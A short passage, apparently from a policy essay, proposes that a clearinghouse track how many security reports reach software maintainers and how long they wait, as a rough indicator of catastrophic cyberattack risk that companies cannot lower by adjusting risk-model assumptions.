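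Budgets are more practical where assessors can count the load. A clearinghouse could record how many security reports arrive each week, how many the maintainers handle and how long the rest wait. It could ask the companies that send the most reports to check them before sending or help pay for repairs. The load would be only a rough guide to the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, but companies could not lower it by changing the assumptions in a risk model.
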